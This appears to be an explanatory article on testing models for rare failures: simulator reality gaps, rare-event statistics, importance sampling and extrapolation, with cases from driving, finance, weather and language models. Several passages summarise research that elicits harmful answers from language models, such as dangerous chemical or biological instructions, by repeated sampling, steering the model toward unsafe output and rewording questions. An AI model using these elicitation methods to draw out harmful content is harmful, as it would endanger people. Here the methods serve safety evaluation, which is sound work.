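Engineers can look up the assumptions in a physics simulator's equations, but a learned world model's accuracy depends on its training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a close match to recorded drives doesn't show that the model is accurate once the tested car leaves the recorded path. The test also won't expose a mistake that the driving software and the world model share. If both learned from the same recordings, for example, both may have learned that vans never stop suddenly.

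### Where simulation and reality differ

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, any of which can differ from reality. The examples come from the van scenario.

| Component | What the simulator might get wrong |
|---|---|
| Scenario (road and conditions) | The road is evenly dry, but the real one has a wet patch |
| Other actors | The van holds its speed, but a real driver might brake |
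| Sensing | The camera sees the van clearly, but low sun would hide it |
| Localisation | The car knows its exact position, but a real one may be half a metre out |
| Vehicle motion | The brakes work at full strength at once, but real ones take time |
| Control hardware | Commands arrive instantly, but a real computer adds a delay |

These differences can make test results wrong in two ways. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the software passes tests that the real car would fail. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that occur only in simulation, and engineers may spend weeks fixing a fault that the car doesn't have.

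To count these errors, testers have to run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. Suppose a company does this with 1,000 scenarios. The car fails 50 in reality and 40 in simulation, including 20 that it fails in both.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Passes in simulation | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

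The simulator missed 30 of the 50 real failures (60%), and 20 of the 40 failures it reported (50%) were false alarms, even though its overall failure rate of 4% was close to the real rate of 5%. The overall rates don't show how many failures occurred in both simulation and reality. The same rates could have come from a simulator that missed all 50 real failures or only 10.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of a simulator's usefulness. The two verdicts matched in 950 of the 1,000 scenarios, but a simulator that passed every scenario, and so caught no failures, would have matched reality just as often.

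The simulator in the table is still useful for finding faults. If the car fails a scenario in simulation, it has a 50% chance of failing it in reality, ten times the average. But a pass reduces the chance of a real failure only from 5% to 3.1%, so it's a weak reason to let the car onto the road. The company could make the test stricter by requiring the car to stay at least 1 m from the van. That would catch more real failures but also cause more false alarms.

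The lender's simulation can have the same problem. Its analysts might adjust the simulated borrowers until 5% of them default, as in year nine, but those who default may be different kinds of people from the real defaulters. If most of the simulated defaulters are young tenants while most of the real ones are self-employed, the simulation will favour a lending rule that rejects good customers and accepts bad ones. The analysts can check for this by comparing simulated and real default rates for each group, at least for the kinds of people the lender has approved before.

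### What researchers have measured

Of the 235 studies in the survey, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measured it. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four families: how well the simulated sensors match real ones, how the software drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, including three that used all four, and 16 made no substantive comparison.

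A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images lead to more accurate verdicts. Using several families isn't enough either, because researchers still have to trace an error in the image through the software's behaviour to the final pass or fail. The survey didn't record how many studies had done this. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for more paired tests that report all four numbers in a table like the one above.

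In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles and ran the same courses in a simulated copy. They tested two kinds of driving software. The end-to-end version used a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular version found obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

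They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on the real track while software adds virtual objects to its sensor readings. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

| Software and course | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
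| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Across all six rows, the car failed 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 simulated ones. The totals are fairly close, but no row has failures in both. The simulator gave a false alarm about the end-to-end software on the hard course and missed the real failures, which were in two other rows.

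With so few failures, chance is a possible explanation. If the modular software were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would occur in the same setting about 8% of the time. Chance is less likely given a further test, in which the researchers gave the software the obstacles' true positions and it completed all eight real runs on the hard course. The fault was therefore in how the software sensed the obstacles, and it did not show up in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner than the real car's.

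Some large errors in the simulator did not change the test result. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 0.87 m further than the real one, which covered 2.87 m. The simulated car also turned left much more tightly. Yet when the modular software was given the true obstacle positions, it completed the hard course every time, both in simulation and in reality.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but it requires a real car and a real track, so it loses much of the speed and low cost of simulation.

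These results matter for official tests. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about conditions outside that comparison. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP's procedure permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car doesn't have to cope with realistic sensor errors. With idealised perception, the robot car's modular software would have passed the hard course, although it failed half of its real runs.

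Running a simulation a thousand times reduces the effect of chance, but every run contains the same mistake about the brakes or the sensors. Agreement between two simulators is also limited evidence that either is accurate, because both may share the mistake.

### Putting a number on the gap

A simulator can improve an estimate of real performance even if many of its verdicts are wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Sim2Val, a method that combines paired tests with a statistical technique called control variates. In its basic form, the technique estimates the real failure rate as

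R − c × (S − S*),

where R is the real failure rate in the paired tests, S is the simulated rate in the same tests, and S* is the simulated rate over a much larger set of scenarios of the same kind. If the paired scenarios happened to be unusually hard, S will be higher than S*, and the formula lowers the estimate. The best value of c is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones.

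With many extra simulations, this method multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the invented table of 1,000 scenarios, ρ is 0.42, so the variance falls by about 18%. The 1,000 physical tests then give as precise an estimate as about 1,220 would alone. The extra simulations are worth running if a company can do so almost for free, but it still needs the physical tests.

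Other researchers try to prove a limit on how far a simulation can be wrong. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model of a small wheeled robot with Gazebo, a detailed simulator. Let x be the robot's position and direction, u the command it receives, f(x, u) the simple model's prediction of where it will be a moment later, and F(x, u, w) Gazebo's prediction, which includes random noise w. They look for a function γ that satisfies

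|E[F(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

where E is the average over the noise. To find it, they choose a grid of positions, run Gazebo 1,000 times for each position and command, and fit γ to the differences. They then add a margin for positions between the grid points and for the limited number of runs. Finally, they design a controller that keeps the robot safe for any error up to γ.

An earlier controller, which ignored the noise, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs in the Gazebo simulator. The new controller hit nothing in 1,000 runs, and the paper's claimed guarantee is 95.95%.

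The proof assumes a finite set of commands, a limit on the variance of the noise, and Lipschitz continuity, meaning a small change in the robot's position can change its next position only by a limited amount. It covers only the average path. A robot that drifts into the left wall of a corridor in half its runs and into the right wall in the other half still has a safe average path down the middle. Gazebo also stands in for reality here, so the result applies to a physical robot only if Gazebo is accurate.

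The figure of 95.95% is also doubtful. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, under which the probability that the average of N runs is wrong by more than δ is at most M / (δ² × N), where M is the limit on the variance. For the robot's position along one axis, the paper gives M = 0.007, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000. These values give a bound of 0.07, but the paper uses 0.0028. Unless one of the printed values is a misprint, the whole guarantee should be about 57%.

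### Simulated markets

When a trading rule is tested on recorded prices, the market can't react to its orders, just as recorded traffic can't react to a car. Market simulators instead reproduce the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting at an exchange, and let the rule add its own orders.

Some market simulators model many individual traders, an approach that *LOB-Bench* (2025) describes as notoriously difficult to match to real data. Others use models that learn from past orders and generate new ones, much as a language model generates text. Testers usually check these models by comparing their output with a real market on ordinary statistics, such as trading volumes and the time between orders. A model can do well on these statistics and still respond wrongly to a large purchase.

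*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026) tests that response directly by adding large orders, split into small pieces, to markets generated by five neural models and measuring how prices move. Part of the movement is mechanical, because a buyer who takes all the cheapest offers has to pay more for the next shares even if nobody else reacts. The experiments were designed to isolate the rest, which comes from simulated traders responding to the purchase. All 25 combinations of model and stock showed an identifiable pattern of price impact, but a simulator also has to get the size of the reaction right before anyone can trust the profits it predicts.

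Engineers can also build the market's reaction to trades into the simulator. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, keep a running total of recent purchases minus sales, giving older trades less and less weight, and use it to adjust what happens next. In their simulator, a large purchase pushes the price up, and part of the rise disappears after the buying stops, as in real markets. They found that whether a strategy made money depended heavily on details of how it placed its orders. A modest error in those details could therefore turn a simulated profit into a real loss.

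*Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) reports that a simulator of German government bond futures produced more realistic price impact when it included the recent balance between buying and selling. *TradeFM* (2026) tested conditions further from normal by adding orders at ten times the usual frequency. It describes the simulated price response as realistic, but real markets seldom provide a comparable episode to check it against.

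### Simulated users

Developers often test an AI agent by having a second language model play the customer, which lets them run thousands of conversations without hiring anyone. OpenAI's replay of coding sessions used a language model to stand in for software tools. A simulated person is harder to check than a simulated tool, because people differ and developers can consult a tool's code.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same agent, built on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but as low as 22.2% in simulation, which understated the rate by up to about two-fifths.

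The simulated customers were too easy to help. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. The lender's test of its assistant would be too easy in the same way if simulated borrowers always began with their loan number and a clear account of their problem.

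More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Four models trained to act as users or sound human made the agent look worse than it did with people, apparently because they struggled to follow their role instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

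The automatic scores also often differed from people's judgements. Each conversation passed or failed based on the final state of the company's database. People judged that 70.6% of the failed conversations had succeeded, and that 33% of the passed ones had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither method is always right. For example, a customer may leave happy without knowing that the agent booked the wrong flight.

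The people in the study were also role-playing, with written instructions and no money at stake, so real customers may be even more impatient. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents cheaply, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

That smaller set needs to include different kinds of people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the disparities grew with age. A lender that tested its assistant only on simulated borrowers could therefore fail to notice that the assistant works badly for some real customers.

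## How much testing does a rare failure need?

The lender can measure a 5% default rate fairly well from 5,000 loans because 250 of them defaulted. Some failures, such as a fatal crash or a chatbot giving a recipe for a poison, are so rare that a test of ordinary size contains none. Finding no failures only puts an upper limit on how often they happen, and testers need an enormous number of cases to make that limit low enough to be useful.

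### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one case. If n test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a model is tested on a number of cases without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 cases without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. The true rate may be far lower. But a model that does fail once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing this test, so a regulator who tested twenty such models should expect one to pass, on average.

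Suppose the lender's staff approved all eleven newly arrived applicants and all eleven repaid. The approximation is rough for so few cases, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 24% for the default rate. So even with no defaults among the eleven, the true default rate for this group could be three times the lender's 8% cutoff.

Showing that a fault affects fewer than one decision in a million takes about 3 million decisions without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million decisions. A lender with 10,000 applications a year would need 300 years to collect 3 million. It could generate that many artificial applications in an afternoon, but they would not be 3 million independent cases if they were slight variations on a few hundred originals.

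A smaller test will probably miss such a fault altogether. If a failure occurs once in ten million cases, the chance that a million-case test contains no example is

(1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

The same arithmetic limits OpenAI's replays of old conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-ten-million failure at least once, a tester would need 30 million cases. A service that handled 100 million conversations a month would produce about ten such failures in that time.

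### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the same formula to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the existing rate on American roads. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by it gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. The table shows this result and the answers to two harder questions. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

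| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
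| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row is so much higher because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed, not the number of miles driven. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers must observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The third row allows a 20% chance that the test fails to show that a safer car is safer. If the car were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

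Many cars safer than human drivers would also fail the 275-million-mile test. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Larger fleets make some of these distances practical. At the same pace, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months, although 11 billion would still take about 20 years. Meanwhile, engineers keep changing the software, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a change can require new evidence. The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 rate would reduce the 275 million miles to 250 million.

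Testers can measure injuries and crashes much sooner, but these are only indirect evidence about deaths. A car might avoid almost every minor collision and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. They recommended adding simulation and other methods, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

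### Bank back-tests with 250 days

Bank supervisors look for a much more common event, but they have far less data. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keep the 1% loss limit and the three coloured zones of the 1996 framework. A bank's zone depends on the larger of two counts of exceptions, one using its actual losses and the other using the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions.

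The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. In the green zone (up to four exceptions), the multiplier used to calculate the requirement is 1.50. It rises to between 1.70 and 1.92 in the amber zone (five to nine) and to 2.00 in the red zone (ten or more), where supervisors may also forbid the bank from using the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these boundaries. The table shows which zone a model would fall into, depending on how often losses actually exceed its limit.

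| Days on which losses exceed the limit | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended rate of exceptions therefore has a 44% chance of falling in the green zone. The guidance says that accepting green results carries "only a small chance" of accepting an inaccurate model. That is true of a model with four or five times the intended rate, but not of one with twice the rate.

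The separate rule for individual trading desks is even more lenient about the 1% limit, because a desk fails only if it has more than twelve exceptions in a year. According to the same probabilities, a desk with three times the intended rate of exceptions would fail this test only 4% of the time. The desk must also pass a test with a 2.5% limit and a check of how well its model explains daily profits.

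More data would help. With 1,000 days of data, supervisors could reject any model with 16 or more exceptions, which would wrongly reject about 5% of accurate models and catch about 85% of those with twice the intended rate of exceptions. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank whose model understated its risk would have held too little capital during that time. These calculations also assume that days are independent, whereas large losses tend to cluster in a crisis.

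### Importance sampling

In a simulation, testers can generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, then correct the results for the difference. This is called importance sampling.

The correction uses the same kind of weights as off-policy evaluation. A run of situation x counts p(x) / q(x) times, where p(x) is the probability of that situation in reality and q(x) is its probability in the test. The testers choose q, whereas a lender's past decisions fix the probabilities in its records.

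Suppose one in 10,000 vans that change lanes in front of a car leaves a gap of less than 10 metres. The driving software fails in 1% of these close cases and never in the others, so its true failure rate is one in a million. Testers simulating ordinary traffic would need about 50 million runs to see 50 failures.

Instead, they make half of the vans pull in close. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are close and about 50 of those end in failure. Each close run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

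50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, the same as for 50 million ordinary runs, which would take 5,000 times as much work.

They would lose this advantage if they guessed wrongly about where failures occur. Suppose they made almost every van pull in close and left only one of the 10,000 runs at an ordinary distance. That run would have a weight of about 10,000, and if the software failed in it, the estimated failure rate would be about 100%. If they left out ordinary distances altogether, they would miss every failure there. The test must therefore give some probability to every situation in which the model could fail, and should give a reasonable share to those that are common in reality.

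### Rare answers from a language model

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a harmful answer may appear only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its most predictable answer, but 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

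Another model judged the answers, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when a single flagged answer counts. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Some of the increase could therefore come from the judge's errors.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version were harmful, with an average weight of 0.0004, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers would be

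250 × 0.0004 / 500 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

To keep the weights from varying wildly, the unsafe version can write just the opening words and leave the original model to finish.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates. That comparison can't confirm the method's accuracy for much rarer answers, because even 10,000 ordinary samples aren't enough to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from zero. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

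Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a model may care more about how it fails than how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for realistic failures. In an ordinary simulation, the behavior of the van's driver and the amount of noise in the camera's images are random. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses them and learns from each run which choices bring the car closer to a crash.

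The program could easily cause a crash by making every sensor fail at once, but that would teach the engineers little. They therefore reward it for choosing likely events. If x₁ to x_T are the disturbances at each step, it looks for a sequence that ends in failure and has the highest possible value of

ln p(x₁) + … + ln p(x_T).

Each probability depends on what has happened so far in the run. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program searches for the most likely path to failure.

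Suppose a search finds two paths to failure. In one, the camera misses the van in three consecutive images, each with a 1% chance, so the path has a probability of one in a million. In the other, the van brakes hard (0.1%) on a wet patch of road (2%), so the probability is 20 in a million. The engineers should normally fix the second problem first.

Neither figure is the car's failure rate. If a thousand other paths to a crash each had a probability of one in a million, together they would be fifty times as likely as the van braking on the wet patch. A search that finds no crash is also weak evidence of safety, because a better search might have found one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes similar points about searches for bad behaviour in language models. Such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use and miss common ones by looking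 in the wrong place.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for failures and estimate their rate using subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A model may write a 20,000-token answer only once in several thousand prompts, but it will exceed 1,000 tokens much more often, and some of the prompts that cause this will be close to prompts that cause even longer answers.

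Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, went as follows:

1. They sent it 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers and kept only changes that left the answer above 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set exceeded 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth exceeded 8,118.
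4. They repeated it once more from 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000.

The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is the product of these shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000.

The test took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such answer. In four other cases, the researchers compared the method with ordinary sampling and found that its averages over five runs agreed with the sampling results. They don't claim to have validated the method for much smaller probabilities.

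The estimate applies only to the prompts in the test, which are little like what people type. A program built each prompt from 40 tokens randomly chosen from a second language model's vocabulary. Changing that second model could change the result greatly. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as forecasts of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

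### Extrapolating from observed extremes

When testers can't produce the rare event, they can try to extrapolate from milder ones, as engineers do when they design flood defences. If a river exceeds 4 metres about once in ten years and 5 metres about once in a hundred, engineers might expect it to exceed 6 metres about once in a thousand years. Extreme-value theory explains why the highest values from many different processes follow a few standard patterns. This example follows the Gumbel distribution, in which making an event ten times as rare always adds the same amount to its size.

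Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, apply this to questions put to a language model. Each question has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that the score exceeded by only one question in n follows a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b.

They find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to larger values of n.

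Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem from a test that produced no harmful answers.

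The researchers tested this with questions meant to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would draw out a harmful answer. To save computing time, they mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been much less accurate. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

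Forecasts based on ten values depend heavily on which questions are in the test. They also assume that the pattern continues beyond the data. If one question in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers a different kind of fault, a test of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of including no such question. The line would then describe only the ordinary questions and couldn't predict that fault.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, whereas popular chatbots answer billions. They also drew the tested questions and the forecast ones from the same source. Attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, so the worst questions in actual use may be more dangerous than forecast.

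### The right failures in the right proportions

All of these estimates depend on how often each situation arises as well as on how the model performs in it:

failure rate = the sum, over all situations, of P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

Simulation can estimate very precisely how often a model fails in a rare condition, at least within the simulator, but extra runs don't improve the estimate of how often that condition occurs. Suppose a lender simulates thousands of severe recessions and finds that the loans its model approves would bankrupt it in 30% of them and almost never in other conditions. If such a recession starts once in 50 years, the risk of bankruptcy is 0.6% a year. If it starts once in 20 years, the risk is 1.5%.

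The lender can't tell from its own records which is right. Ten years of records count as only ten cases, so if they contain no severe recession, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance of one in any year. Longer national records would narrow the range, but some of those years would come from economies very different from today's.

Adaptive stress testing is less sensitive to such errors, since a crash it finds can be worth fixing even if its probability is uncertain. But wrong probabilities could still lead engineers to fix an unlikely failure before a likely one. The search can also only combine events that the simulator can produce, so it misses any situation that nobody has built into the simulator, however often that situation occurs in reality.

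## Why do conditions with no precedent escape these tests?

Testers need at least a description of a rare condition to estimate how often a model fails in it. The lender can simulate a severe recession thousands of times because it knows what a recession is. It can't simulate something that nobody has recorded or thought of, such as a six-month halt to loan repayments before any government had ordered one. Longer records and extra simulation runs don't help. Testers can draw conclusions about such a condition only by assuming that it resembles known conditions in some particular way, and the tests can't check that assumption.

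### What the record leaves open

Suppose a tenth of next year's loans fall under a new regime. The overall default rate will be

D = 0.9 × D(old) + 0.1 × D(new).

The back-test estimates D(old) at about 5% but puts no limit on D(new), which could be anything from 0 to 100%. D could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. Ten times as many loans from the old regime would reduce the standard error of D(old) from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points, but the range for D would still be ten points wide.

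To narrow that range, the lender has to assume some link between the old conditions and the new ones. Suppose unemployment stayed between 4% and 7% throughout the lender's ten-year record, and the default rate always equalled the unemployment rate. One analyst expects this to continue, so she predicts a 12% default rate if unemployment reaches 12%. Another thinks that people who lose their jobs in a deep recession will struggle to find new ones, so he expects the default rate to rise three points for each point of unemployment above 7%, and predicts 22%. Both formulas fit the record perfectly, and both would fit a hundred-year record in which unemployment stayed between 4% and 7%.

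Weaker assumptions give a wider range of possible default rates. If the lender assumes only that defaults don't fall as unemployment rises, the default rate at 12% unemployment is at least 7%, with no useful upper limit. If it also assumes that each extra point of unemployment adds at most three percentage points to the default rate, the rate is at most 22%. The safety proof for the small wheeled robot used a similar limit to fill the spaces between grid points, but the researchers had measurements on every side of those spaces. The lender has measurements only from lower unemployment, so evidence for its three-point limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as a recession in another country.

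Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that weather models, too, can extrapolate well only with explicit assumptions about how relationships continue beyond the data. Forecasters who use physics have a strong assumption of this kind, because the equations of atmospheric motion don't change when a temperature passes its historical maximum, but lenders have no comparable equations for borrowers.

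A new regime can also change what an input means. Suppose the lender's model scores existing customers who want a second loan. One in five has missed a payment in the past six months. Of these customers, 17% default, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall default rate is 5%. The model refuses the first group and approves the second. Then the government halts repayments for six months. No payments are due, so by the end of the halt every customer has a clean record. The model now predicts a 2% risk for every customer and approves them all, although 5% would default even if the halt had no effect on their finances. The model would still pass a back-test on the previous ten years.

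### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can produce only conditions that its rules allow and its users request. Suppose the lender's program has ten levels each of unemployment, interest rates and rents, which makes 1,000 combinations. Even if the analysts ran each combination a thousand times, none of the million runs would include a repayment halt, because the program has no rule that suspends payments.

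A programmer could quickly add a rule for a payment halt to the simulation once somebody had thought of it, but would then have to decide what simulated borrowers do with the money they aren't repaying. Fewer borrowers may default when payments resume if they save the money, but more may default if they take on new commitments, such as a more expensive flat. The lender's record contains no payment halt, so the programmer can't use it to choose between these assumptions.

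A simulator can model some conditions that fall outside the range testers choose. If unemployment has never exceeded 9% in the lender's country, the analysts may test rates only up to 10%. Picking scenarios at random doesn't solve this, because someone still has to set the range to pick from.

A scenario can also include the right condition but get its effects wrong. The analysts might raise unemployment to 15% but let simulated borrowers find new jobs as quickly as real borrowers did in years when few people were looking for work. The simulation would then leave out long job searches, which are one of the main reasons mass unemployment causes defaults.

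### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Researchers can rarely measure how a model behaves in new conditions, because they have no data from those conditions to compare with its output. One solution is to hide part of the record from the model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones. They tested whether an AI model could learn enough from weaker storms to forecast "gray swans", which are physically possible but stronger than any storm in its training data.

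They used FourCastNet, which takes 20 atmospheric variables and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses each prediction as its next input to forecast several days ahead. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and was not given the laws of physics.

Meteorologists rank cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. In ERA5, storms of Category 3 and above have a central pressure below about 988 hectopascals (hPa), and Sun and colleagues defined Category 5 as below 970 hPa. They made five training sets from data for 1979 to 2015.

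| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the record, but no strong cyclones | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a tropical storm of about Category 3 or above (25% of the record) | Far too weak |
| None in the western Pacific | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Much better than with no strong cyclones, worse than with the full set |
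| None in the North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in that ocean only | Much better than with no strong cyclones, worse than with the full set |

The researchers trained five versions of FourCastNet on each training set, starting each version from different random values. Each of the resulting 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised processors. The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. The five models trained on each set therefore produced 5 × 51 = 255 forecasts from a given starting time.

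Hurricane Lee, in 2023, shows the difference. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full set, or after random removal, reached Category 5, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then recover slowly. In all 255 of their forecasts, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

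The other storms gave similar results. When the researchers started a forecast after a storm had passed 988 hPa, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

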